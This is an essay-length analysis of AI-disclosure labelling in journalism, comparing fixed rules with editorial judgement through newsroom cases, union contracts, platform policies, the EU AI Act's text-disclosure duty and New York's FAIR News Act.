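Even a carefully written rule will give the wrong answer in some cases, because every rule is a generalisation. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the diners. In Schauer's terms, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about other things that annoy diners, such as a noisy child.

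If a business bans dogs but its owner lets in any that seem quiet, the staff have to judge each dog individually, and the ban no longer determines which dogs get in. For Schauer, people are following a rule only if they sometimes apply it even when an exception would better serve its purpose.

A newsroom might require a label on every item that contains a machine-composed sentence, so that readers know when software made choices they would otherwise credit to the reporter. The library story would need a label if the reporter accepted one reworded sentence about opening hours. The column Turner worried about would not, because its author wrote every sentence, even though the whole argument came from a chatbot. A rule requiring a label for any AI use would cover that column, but it would also cover every article that anyone has spell-checked.

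Kaplow would say that rules needn't be crude. A rule can list dozens of cases and treat each differently, and a standard can be quite simple. A more detailed rule fits individual cases better, but it takes longer to write and fewer people will read it to the end.

### The case for explicit rules

An editor who decides whether an article needs a label usually has a reason not to add one, since labels reduce trust and readers rarely discover unlabelled AI. Readers were already complaining when the Wall Street Journal had to judge Druckenmiller's op-ed. According to Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, Paul Gigot answered that AI is a "fact of modern life" and that the piece gave the author's "genuine opinion". He also dismissed the critics as "media hall monitors", LoGiurato reports. Almost any contributor could meet the "genuine opinion" standard, because hardly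 anyone signs an op-ed they disagree with.

Schauer regards rules as a way of allocating power. A rule moves the decision from the person handling the case to the person who wrote the rule. But publishers, who write disclosure rules, have the same interest in avoiding labels as their editors. VG and Dagbladet started with clear rules and then loosened them. Still, whoever writes a rule has to choose the wording before knowing which embarrassing story it will apply to, and outsiders can compare the old wording with the new if the rule changes.

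Explicit rules can also make labels mean the same thing across publications. The Financial Times put a notice on Ricardo Hausmann's condensed column, while the Journal ran Druckenmiller's without one. *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* (Drezner, 2026) compares the two cases and the very different reactions to them. Readers who saw both columns would reasonably have guessed that AI played a larger part in Hausmann's.

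Disclosure can also vary within one company. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) found that the label depends on whether the newsroom has a union and what its contract says. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these stories carry the reporter's name after "Reporting by", along with the words "Produced with AI assistance". At the Sacramento Bee, where reporters withhold their bylines, the credit goes to the editor.

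McClatchy's case also weakens the argument, because written contracts caused part of the inconsistency. A rule makes labels consistent only among the people it binds, so consistency across a country's newspapers would require publishers to adopt the same rule. Zier and Diakopoulos prefer flexibility because outlets have different goals and readers. That is a good reason for a children's news site to explain AI differently from a financial newspaper, but a less persuasive one for the same tool's output to carry a different credit in Sacramento than elsewhere.

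Staff and freelancers also deserve to know the rules before they can be punished for breaking them. After the New York Times published a book review plagiarised with the help of AI, the paper's union complained in a letter to management that journalists were told to use AI "ethically" but "given little guidance on what exactly that means". A freelancer who writes for five outlets may have to satisfy five unwritten standards for what counts as significant use.

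A written rule helps only those who know about it, though. Tofel, discussing Hausmann, says that breaking a publication's rules is bad, "assuming you know them". An editor could tell writers the rule in the commissioning email. A standard with plenty of examples can also give fair warning, but the more examples it has, the more it resembles a rule.

The last argument for fixed rules is that they can be enforced. Politico's contract with its journalists required the company to give notice before introducing AI and to maintain human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken those terms with AI summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. In its announcement of a national AI campaign that December, included in *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns*, NewsGuild called the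 win "groundbreaking". The union could not have won the same case if the contract had only promised responsible use of AI.

But the arbitrator could establish whether Politico had given notice, whereas an editor who bans machine-composed sentences has no comparable way of checking who composed them. The scholarly journals' rules were explicit too, and few authors obeyed them. A newsroom can make its rule easier to check by tying it to something that leaves a record, such as whether an editor opened and approved the text in the publishing system.

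### The case for judgement

Broad rules produce many uninformative labels. Belgian publishers have adopted such a rule in WE MEDIA's *Charte IA* (2026), which requires any editorial or commercial communication generated wholly or partly by AI to indicate this clearly. Because the rule covers generation, it seems to exclude spell-checking and transcription. But "partly" could include an article with one AI-written sentence, which would carry much the same notice as an article written entirely by AI.

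California has tried something similar with chemicals. Since the 1980s, Proposition 65 has required businesses to warn customers about exposure to substances that can cause cancer or birth defects. A business risks a lawsuit if it omits a warning and loses little by adding an unnecessary one, so warnings now appear in car parks, hotels and restaurants. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers because roasting produces a small amount of a listed chemical. People who see the same warning on coffee and solvent learn very little about how risky either one is.

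People who favour rules can reply that the problem is a badly placed threshold. The newsroom could require labels only on articles that AI mostly wrote, and readers would see far fewer labels. That is true, but a newsroom that fears criticism will tend to label too much under any rule, for the same reason that California's hotels do.

News executives mainly object to fixed rules because the tools change faster than the rules. "The AI world moves incredibly fast", Jane Barrett of Reuters told CJR, so publishers have to keep reviewing their policies. A rule from 2023 that required journalists to disclose "use of ChatGPT" would not have covered other chatbots or, within a couple of years, the AI built into their word processors.

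Newsrooms can rewrite their rules, however, and many do. France Médias Monde's *Bonnes pratiques IA* (2025) is the second version of the French international broadcaster's rules, and it provides for periodic reviews. AP has issued three sets of rules in three years. A rule also lasts longer if it depends on what the software did. For example, a rule about whether a person or a machine composed a paragraph needn't change when a better model comes out. The reasons for the rule might change, though, because a label would tell readers less if they came to assume that AI drafts most routine news.

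### The professor's column

Hausmann's case can look like an absurd result of a fixed rule. His column on President Trump's tariffs, which the Financial Times published on 13 August 2026, drew on an idea about hidden American earnings abroad that he had been working on for more than 20 years. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reports that the newspaper added its note three days later, and that the note also cited its ban on AI in the writing process.

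Tofel doubts that a rule against using AI to condense your own work makes sense, and Drezner quotes Ren LaForme of Poynter, who asks how this differs from having AI cut 200 words from a draft. Drezner himself thinks Hausmann clearly broke the paper's rules, but that it is much less clear how serious the offence was.

The rule looks less absurd if condensing a text changes more than its length. Alpert (2026), in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy for engineers at the software company Clay, argues that wording and structure determine which ideas stand out, so an author has to make sure that each one is intended. Software that cuts a 1,500-word draft to 800 words also selects what to emphasise. Hausmann may have checked the result carefully, but readers had been calling the column AI slop in the comments before the FT said anything, which suggests that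 they noticed more than the cuts.

There is also a practical reason for a rule that covers Hausmann even if his own use was harmless. To excuse harmless condensing, an editor would need both drafts of every column and the time to compare them. The FT instead imposed a flat ban, which is easy to explain. The penalty in this case was two sentences above a column that stayed online. That seems fairly mild, though Hausmann also had to put up with newspaper stories about a Harvard professor who used AI, and few of the people mocking him will have cared about the difference between condensing and writing.

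The note was better than most AI labels because it specified what the AI had done and what it had worked from, which "AI-assisted" would not have done. Much of the apparent unfairness comes from the FT treating a disclosure as a reprimand. A newspaper that allowed condensing could have printed only the first half of the note.

### A thousand items

How often each approach goes wrong depends on what a newspaper publishes. Suppose it publishes 1,000 items, as follows:

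- 300 involve no AI.
- 560 involve AI only for spelling, transcription or finding documents, and the reporter checked the results.
- 40 contain a little machine-composed text that hardly matters, such as a reworded sentence about opening hours.
- 80 are mostly machine-composed.
- 20 contain only a person's words, but a chatbot supplied the argument or chose the material.

If readers need a label on the last two groups, 100 items would be labelled. Navaroli would want more, but many of the other practitioners would accept roughly that number. These numbers are invented, although the share of items with machine-composed text (120 items) is not far from the 9% of newspaper articles that Pangram flagged.

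Under the rule "label any AI use", the newspaper labels 700 items, 600 of them needlessly. Under "label machine-composed text", it labels 120 items, 40 of them needlessly, and misses the 20 items in which AI supplied the argument or chose the material.

How well case-by-case judgement works depends on how often editors are wrong. If they err on one in ten of the items that involve AI, they miss 10 of the 100 that need a label and add 60 needless labels to the other 600. Editors who worry about losing readers' trust might, for example, leave out 40% of the needed labels but add needless ones to only 2% of the other items. The rule might also work less well in practice, so the table's last row assumes that a quarter of the items with machine-composed text go unlabelled because their writers don't disclose it.

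| Approach | Labels | Needless labels | Missed disclosures | Share of labels that readers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label any AI use | 700 | 600 | 0 | 14% |
| Label machine-composed text | 120 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Editors who err on one item in ten | 150 | 60 | 10 | 60% |
| Editors who prefer not to label | 72 | 12 | 40 | 83% |
| Label machine-composed text, but a quarter of writers keep quiet | 90 | 30 | 40 | 67% |

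The rule "label any AI use" catches 20 more items than the composition rule, but it also adds 560 needless labels, or 28 for each extra item caught. Few readers would keep reading labels that matter only one time in seven, so some of those 20 disclosures would go unnoticed.

The composition rule and the editors who err one time in ten perform similarly. The editors miss 10 fewer disclosures but add 20 more needless labels, so they do better if a missed disclosure is more than twice as bad as a needless label. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it assumes that the editors' mistakes are honest.

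An editor who prefers not to label makes fewer mistakes than the rule, 52 against 60, but 40 of the editor's mistakes are missed disclosures, so the total is a poor way to compare them. If a missed disclosure is even one and a half times as bad as a needless label, the rule does better than that editor.

The rule loses this advantage once a quarter of the writers ignore it. It then misses as many disclosures as the reluctant editors do and adds more needless labels. A newsroom that adopts a rule without checking whether writers follow it may therefore gain nothing.

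### Union contracts

American journalists have tried to get AI rules into their union contracts, which bind the employer for several years. The NewsGuild, the largest American journalists' union, has negotiated 283 contracts at news organisations, and 57 of them mention AI, Bauder reports. The first such deals date from 2023.

Some union contracts require disclosure. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes a clause under which the company must clearly identify certain material as "AI-Generated Content". Many contracts also set up a joint committee of managers and union members, because the technology keeps changing. Technology staff at the New York Times won such a committee after an eight-day strike, and it must meet twice a year if the union asks. The committee lets the two sides discuss new tools before the contract runs out.

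ProPublica has refused to set fixed terms for AI in its union contract. Its union, which has about 150 members, has been negotiating a first contract since December 2023 and held a 24-hour strike on 8 April 2026, according to Poynter (2026). The union had joined 16 others at nonprofit newsrooms in asking for guarantees that included a disclosure policy and no layoffs over AI, according to The Objective's *Workers at nation’s largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* (2026). Tyson Evans, a ProPublica executive, told Bauder it would be "a mistake to freeze editorial decisions in a contract", and told Columbia Journalism Review that it was too soon to know where the tools would end up.

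Kaplow's analysis gives Evans some support. ProPublica publishes long investigations that vary a lot, so it would take years for a detailed rule to apply to enough cases to justify the work of writing it. But the union wants protection against future managers' decisions, and a policy that managers can change at will doesn't provide that. Evans also said that ProPublica had promised the union not to use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work, so it can evidently commit itself on AI when it is confident that it won't want to change its mind.

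The Times case shows even more clearly that the dispute is partly about power. The paper's editorial principles already forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. The union asked for the same requirement in the contract, and management resisted, arguing that it needs flexibility as the technology changes. Both sides accept the rule for now but disagree about whether the Times should be able to drop it without the union's agreement.

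Other publishers have been just as reluctant. In Italy, the main journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers wouldn't accept basic rules on AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. At McClatchy, a senior manager said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated stories wherever a contract didn't prohibit it. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer in Idaho, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters there feared falling behind in page views, which their managers track, if they refused. Individual judgement is of little use to reporters who expect to be penalised for exercising it.

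### Bans

Some newsrooms ban AI-generated articles, which removes the need to label them. The French news magazine L'Express announced such a ban in October 2026 (White, 2026, *L’Express Bans AI-Generated Articles*). Splann !, an investigative newsroom in Brittany, goes further and bans text, images and sound made with generative AI. It has also backed a campaign for a "no generative AI" label, which would mark human work.

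Bans are popular outside journalism too. English-language Wikipedia has forbidden its editors to use AI to draft or modify articles, partly because language models can change a text's meaning even when the instructions are precise, according to hi-tech.ua's *Wikipedia bans using AI for creating and editing articles*. Alpert makes the same point about condensing, and Wikipedia has turned it into a rule for volunteers whom nobody can supervise.

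A ban is easy for readers to understand, and it saves the newsroom from deciding how much AI use requires a label. But the newsroom still has to decide what counts as AI-generated. L'Express would have to say whether its ban covers a translated article or a draft tightened by AI, and the answer would be as arbitrary as any disclosure threshold. A ban also gives writers more reason to hide their use of AI. A reporter who uses AI on a deadline can be honest under a label rule by adding the label, but under a ban would have to admit to breaking the rules.

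### Games and self-published books

Steam and Amazon receive far more products than their staff could judge one at a time, so both have had to write rules that creators can apply to their own work. Since September 2023, Amazon has asked authors who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated material. Text, images and translations count as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if the author edited them heavily afterwards. Authors who wrote the book themselves and used AI only to brainstorm, edit or check it don't have to declare anything.

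This separates the Plain Dealer's articles from Turner's borrowed argument, as the composition test does. The rule that editing never turns generated text into assisted text is useful, because otherwise every author could claim to have edited enough. But Amazon doesn't print the answers on the book's page, so collecting them may help it manage its shop but discloses nothing to readers.

Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers to declare their use of AI since January 2024, and Steam shows customers what they declare. If a game uses AI to generate material during play, its developers must also explain how they will stop it from producing illegal content, since nobody can check that material in advance.

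In November 2025 Tim Sweeney, who runs Valve's competitor Epic Games, argued that an AI tag makes no sense in a game shop because nearly all future games will involve AI. His prediction may well be right, and it would be a serious objection to a rule requiring disclosure of any AI use. In January 2026 Valve changed its form to clarify that developers need not declare AI tools that only make them more efficient, but must declare AI content that ships with the game and that players see or hear. A programmer can now use AI to fix a bug without declaring it, but a studio must declare scenery painted with AI.

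### A default duty with exemptions

Valve's change is a compromise between rules and judgement. It starts with a broad duty to disclose, then lists the uses that are exempt. California did the same with coffee, which its regulator exempted from cancer warnings in 2019, after the judge's ruling. The European Union's duty to label AI text also has an exemption.

For a newspaper, the policy might read as follows:

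1. Tell readers whenever AI has composed, selected or changed material in an article.
2. No notice is necessary for spelling and grammar corrections, for transcripts that the reporter has checked against the recording, for finding documents that the reporter then reads, or for a headline or single sentence that an editor has checked against the story.
3. Anything that is not on the list needs a notice until the standards editor adds it.
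4. The standards editor publishes every change to the list, with the date and the reason.

The third clause matters most. Under a standard such as "disclose significant uses", a reporter who is unsure can decide that a new use is insignificant and say nothing. Under this clause, the reporter has to disclose it or ask for an exemption, and the standards editor considers the question once for everybody. New tools are also less of a problem, because the newsroom labels too much for a few weeks instead of too little.

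In the thousand-item example, suppose that the list covers 540 of the 560 items with only minor help and 30 of the 40 with a little machine-composed text. The newspaper would needlessly label the other 30. Supplying an argument isn't on the list, so the newspaper would catch most of the articles whose argument came from a chatbot. Suppose it misses five because their writers thought of the chatbot's help as research. The total of 30 needless labels and 5 missed disclosures is better than any row in the table. This result depends on a well-chosen list and truthful writers, and the composition rule did much worse when a quarter of the writers weren't truthful.

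The exemptions are the weak point, because each one is itself a rule and can cover too much. If the newspaper exempts "cutting for space", the reporter on the library story may rely on that exemption to give the AI the whole article and get back a different one. An exemption is safer if it depends on a check that someone can describe, as the one for transcripts does. A newspaper could exempt cuts that only delete whole sentences, if the writer has read what was deleted. Hausmann's column would qualify if the AI made only such cuts to his draft, but would need a note if it rewrote his sentences.

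## Disclosure rules in law: the European Union and New York

The wording of a disclosure exemption matters more in a law than in a newspaper's policy, because legislators can't revise it as quickly. The European Union and New York's legislature have both written a broad duty to disclose AI text, with exemptions. The EU exempts text that a person has properly checked, as long as somebody takes responsibility for publishing it. New York's bill, which still needs the governor's signature, exempts text that is eligible for copyright, which depends largely on how much of it a person wrote.

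### Who has to disclose in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains one duty for deepfakes and another for text. The text duty requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public "on matters of public interest" to disclose that use. The fullest interpretation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national regulators will presumably start from them.

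The duty falls on the "deployer", the Act's word for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In a newsroom, the deployer is the publisher. Reporters who use AI on the job have no separate duty, and the publisher is still the deployer if freelancers run the software on its behalf and under its control. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, so a resident can post a complaint about the library closure written by a chatbot without labelling it.

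Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that their AI text will reach readers there. The European Commission gives the example of a deepfake on the globally accessible internet, which suggests that an American newspaper with subscribers in Paris has to comply. The newspaper would not have to comply if its article reached Paris by a route it could neither foresee nor control.

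Guest columns fit this scheme badly, because an organisation that only distributes what somebody else made with AI isn't a deployer. Druckenmiller decided to use a chatbot for his op-ed and the Wall Street Journal only printed the result, so the Journal probably wouldn't have had a duty to disclose. Any duty would have been Druckenmiller's, if writing the column counted as professional activity. The question may never matter, because the exemption for edited text would cover most op-eds.

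The definition fits Google better. Google writes headlines in Discover with its own AI, so it is a deployer there, not just a distributor. The headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" presented a claim about government policy as fact to anyone whose feed included it. If Google showed that headline in the EU today without a proper human check, it would probably have to label it for readers.

Apple's notification summaries are more likely to fall outside the disclosure duty. The European Commission doesn't regard a news summary as published if only the person who prompted the chatbot can see it, and an iPhone's summary exists only on its owner's phone. Makers of AI systems have a separate duty to embed machine-readable marks in their systems' output, but people can't see these marks on a lock screen.

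### Which texts the EU rule covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even if they have to pay. Internal memos and private messages don't count. The text also has to convey knowledge, opinions or facts to need disclosure, so a newspaper doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote its "Read more" button.

The European Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, which is nearly identical to the library story. Another is a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, about how diets affect a disease. Fantasy novels and most advertising copy fall outside the category. Business Insider's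 lottery results probably do too, but it would be risky for a newspaper to assume the same of anything closer to news.

The duty has no minimum amount of AI text. The AI Act exempts makers of AI systems from machine-readable marking when their software only helps with "standard editing", but Article 50(4) has no matching exception for publishers. Read literally, it might require a label on an article in which software reworded one sentence. Whether a newspaper must label anything therefore depends almost entirely on the exemption for text that people have checked.

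### What counts as a human check

The exemption applies only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither are automated checks, a written editorial policy or a "cursory" approval. An article that one AI system writes and another edits needs a label if the human editor only corrects the spelling.

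A newspaper in the EU that ran a quotation story machine like Dagbladet's would have to consider carefully whether its reporters review the substance of each draft. A reporter who checks the quotes against the original story and can say why they are reliable has done so, but one who only smooths a few phrases before publishing has not. The finished articles might look identical, so a regulator would need to know what the reporter did.

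The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes to an article after the editor has signed it off. For example, the editor of the library story might approve every word, and the publishing system might then generate a shorter headline for search engines overnight. That headline, "Elm Street library closes after 5–4 vote", would need either a label or another review by the editor. This rule is sensible because the software can introduce an error after the last person who could catch it has finished checking.

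The condition about responsibility is easier for a newspaper to meet. Somebody, usually the publishing company, must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find the responsible party's name and contact details easily. This is close to Pachal's view of what a byline is for. A fictitious journalist like "Margaux Blanchard" couldn't bear that responsibility, but the company that published her essays could.

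The guidelines are least clear about ordinary editing. Under them, news organisations may rely on their existing editorial processes to qualify, but having a policy isn't enough if nobody engages with the text. In many newsrooms, a routine 200-word item gets only a quick read from one editor. A regulator could fairly call that either an established professional standard or a cursory approval. Publishers can reduce the risk by recording who checked each AI draft and what they changed.

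Still, the exemption gives publishers that dislike labels a good incentive to have someone check the facts, which also protects readers from errors. It doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article. The Plain Dealer's machine-drafted stories would need no label in the EU if someone really checked the facts. Hausmann's condensed column wouldn't need one either, so the Financial Times's own rule is stricter than the law.

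Editorial review doesn't exempt deepfakes from disclosure. If the newspaper cloned its reporter's voice to read the library story aloud, it would have to tell listeners at the start, even if an editor had approved the whole recording. The European Commission lists the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters among its examples of deepfakes. The distinction is reasonable because checking the words doesn't stop listeners from thinking they are hearing the reporter.

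### Labels, the code and fines

When the law requires a disclosure, it has to be clear, separate from its surroundings and visible by the time a person first encounters the text. The European Commission says that for an article, the disclosure must come at the start. Information that readers can easily miss, such as a line in the terms of use or a notice under several layers of menus, doesn't count. A policy page is therefore not enough on its own, and a note at the end of an article probably isn't either. Discover's old warning, which appeared only after a tap on "See more", would also fail.

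Publishers can consult a voluntary code that independent experts wrote with input from more than 187 participants. The European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code's guidance on where to place labels and its optional EU icon, which comes in three versions. Audio can't display an icon, so publishers can use a spoken disclaimer instead, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

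Readers could become more familiar with an icon they see everywhere than with one newspaper's own wording. Like other short labels, though, the icon may suggest that no journalist was involved. Under the EU rule that would often be true, because articles that somebody checked don't need the label. A short label is therefore less misleading in the EU than in a newsroom that labels edited AI drafts, though that could change if EU publishers start labeling such drafts as a precaution.

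Signing the code makes compliance easier to prove but doesn't change the duty. If the European Commission judges the code adequate, regulators will concentrate on whether signatories keep to it, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Publishers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's, which is a lot of paperwork for a local newspaper that publishes only a few AI-generated briefs a week.

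Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small publisher with €4 million up to €120,000. When setting a fine, regulators have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, such as a rival newspaper or a subscriber, can start a case by complaining.

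Publishers don't have to label AI text that they published before 2 August 2026. Text that AI wrote before that date but a newspaper published on or after it needs a label unless someone checked it. Some companies had until 2 December, but only to add machine-readable marking.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's bill S8451-B, the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, passed the state Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* reports that no other state bill on AI in the news has advanced as far.

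The operative part of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) is two sentences long, much shorter than the EU's rule and its guidelines. The first sentence requires a label on news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The second exempts content eligible for copyright registration.

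The bill defines "news media" as any publication or programme with news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment, in any medium. The content only has to be accessible in New York, so the bill could reach nearly every news site in the world. Because it isn't limited to matters of public interest, lottery results, football scores and weather reports would need labels if AI wrote them. This would particularly affect the weather stories in Advance's newspapers.

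It is less clear who has to add the label. The subject of "shall conspicuously imprint" is the content, so the sentence doesn't identify who is responsible. A court would presumably hold the publisher responsible, but it would be harder to decide who that is for a Discover headline above a newspaper's article, where both Google and the newspaper have published something. It would also be harder to assign responsibility when a columnist never told the editor about the chatbot.

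The label must appear at the top of the page, image or video, or at the start of an audio item, and state that generative AI "substantially created" the content. The bill doesn't prevent a newspaper from adding that the AI worked from a reporter's notes and that an editor checked the result, and the experiments on labels suggest that newspapers should add this.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these requirements. After giving the publisher at least five days' notice, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to stop breaking the law, without having to prove that the missing label harmed anyone. The court can also impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't specify whether each article is a separate offence, so the penalty for 100 unlabelled articles could be $1,000 if the court treats them as one offence, or $496,000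 if it counts each one separately.

An earlier version of the bill also required a person to review AI content before publication, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The legislature dropped that requirement, so the bill as passed would let a newspaper publish AI articles that nobody has read if it labels them.

### When copyright decides

US copyright protects only what people create. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named a machine as its sole author. Works that a person and a machine make together are harder to judge. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't make the user an author, because the software still determines how they are carried out.

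A person can still own the copyright in part of a work made with AI. If they feed their own writing into the tool and it remains recognisable in the output, they keep the copyright in that writing. They can also get protection by creatively selecting and arranging the AI's output, or by rewriting it enough to add something original. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for its words and the arrangement of its pictures, but not for the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

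Under New York's bill, an editor with a machine-written draft would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Decide whether generative AI substantially composed the article. If it didn't, no label is necessary.
2. Find the wording, selection and arrangement that came from a person.
3. Decide whether that human share shows a little creativity, which is all that American copyright law demands.
4. If it does, decide whether the exemption covers the whole article or only the human share.

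The bill doesn't specify whether a human-written part makes a whole article eligible for copyright, and most of the bill's effect depends on the answer. For example, AI might draft 800 words from a reporter's notes, and an editor might replace the first 100 with her own opening. Her opening is eligible for copyright. If it makes the whole article eligible, the article needs no label, even though a machine wrote seven-eighths of it. This reading fits the bill's wording quite well, since the Copyright Office registers such works if the applicant disclaims the machine's part. It would also let any publisher avoid the label by rewriting a paragraph.

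On the narrower reading, the exemption protects only the editor's 100 words, and the newspaper still has to label the rest. This is closer to what the bill's supporters wanted. But material that AI composed is hardly ever eligible for copyright, so the exemption would have almost no effect, and courts are reluctant to treat a sentence in a law as pointless. A publisher's lawyer would have the stronger argument, unless a judge gave more weight to the legislature's stated purpose.

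Copyright also doesn't protect facts, so an editor who corrects four errors in a machine's draft has added nothing that counts towards authorship. The reporter's three days of interviews count only if her own sentences survive in the text. An editor who leaves the errors in but replaces dull sentences with livelier ones becomes an author. The EU instead requires fact-checking and ignores changes to style, which is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether to believe the story.

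Relying on copyright makes some sense. Copyright law already has a test for whether a human created something, so the legislature didn't have to invent one. The choice is also somewhat fair, because a publisher that claims the exclusive right to an article is claiming that people created at least some of it, and one that can't make that claim has to tell readers why. But a label declaring that AI "substantially created" an article would give competitors an argument that they may copy it, which would give publishers one more reason to avoid labels.

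Nobody decides the question in advance, either. An article has copyright protection from the moment someone writes it, whether or not the publisher registers it, and few newspapers ask the Copyright Office about individual stories. The editor would have to guess, on deadline, how the Office might rule if someone applied. The bill fixes the label and the penalties but leaves a great deal to judgement.

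### The case for the bill

Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic sponsored the bill, and its main backers are unions. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) campaigned for it alongside the unions of film and television writers, actors and directors. The NewsGuild's president, Susan DeCarava, called the bill "an important first step". In WGA East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), the sponsors and the writers' union argue that it will restore trust in professional journalism.

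The experiments on labels don't support that hope. If the bill helps human journalists, it will probably do so by making readers think less of AI-written articles, so that publishers have less to gain from replacing reporters.

In the findings at the start of the New York State Senate's text, the legislature declares a strong government interest in preserving "human news work" and an urgent need to stop companies from using AI at the expense of news workers. It also says that AI content contains false claims and plagiarises its sources. So the bill has two purposes, to inform readers and to protect jobs. The second explains why a careful human check doesn't exempt an article, since the check makes an AI draft more reliable but doesn't help the reporter who would otherwise have written it.

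McClatchy's inconsistent credits give supporters a better argument, since a state law would require the same label in newsrooms with and without a union. Newspapers that disclose their AI use would also be less likely to lose out to competitors that don't, because the competitors would have to label their articles too. That only works if the competitors expect someone to check. If the attorney general has a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovering an unlabelled article, a first penalty of $1,000 costs the publisher $10 on average.

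### The case against it

The bill doesn't define "substantially," its most important word. If the reporter on the library story writes 750 words and keeps 150 from a chatbot, most people would call the article hers. They might hesitate if those 150 words were the opening and the conclusion. If AI condenses her 1,500-word draft to 900 words, every sentence may be partly hers and partly the software's. The phrase "otherwise created" adds to the uncertainty, because it could include Turner's writer, who composes every sentence but takes the argument from a chatbot. A cautious newspaper would label all of these articles, and readers would learn little from the labels.

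A second objection is constitutional. The First Amendment generally stops the government from telling newspapers what to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers publish replies from political candidates they had criticised. Courts do allow governments to require plain factual statements in advertising, but news articles aren't advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money went to charity. That information was also true, and many people would have wanted to know it, but the Court suggested that the state could publish it itself.

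New York would probably have to show that it had a compelling reason for the label and had written the law no more broadly than necessary. Preventing deception is a strong reason, but the legislature also included preserving jobs in the text, which is a much weaker one. The copyright exemption doesn't help the state either, because whether an editor's changes are creative has little to do with whether the article deceives anyone. The state could argue that one factual line, unlike a politician's reply, doesn't change what the newspaper says about its subject. *Riley* makes that argument difficult, though no court has yet considered a label exactly like this one.

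Enforcement would also require the government to examine newsroom records. A detector can't show who composed a sentence or whether an editor's changes were creative, so the attorney general would need notes, drafts and chat logs, which the bill lets the office subpoena. Those records could identify confidential sources. New York's shield law lets journalists withhold such material, which would leave the attorney general with little evidence. An honest attorney general might therefore bring very few cases. The attorney general is also an elected politician whom the same newspapers investigate, and a vindictive one could choose which newspapers to subpoena.

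EU regulators will also need records from newsrooms, and they still have to ask an intrusive question, but a simpler one: who checked this, and what did they check? An editor can answer that without handing over the reporter's conversations with a chatbot.

### Waiting for the governor

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to decide on the FAIR News Act. On 4 November it was among 388 bills awaiting her decision, according to NYPIRG, a consumer and civic group that urged her to approve it (*Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate of Hundreds of Bills*, 2026). By 23 November she had acted on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21 of them (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). No decision on the FAIR News Act appears to have been public by 24 November.

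One of those vetoes blocked another AI notice, a bill that would have made AI platforms display a warning that their output "may be inaccurate". Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, traces the bill to 2024, when Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers, including Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, who then introduced it. Hochul wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to every generative AI system regardless of context. She objected that it would apply to artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact, and that it might violate federal free-speech protections. Trade groups for companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds.

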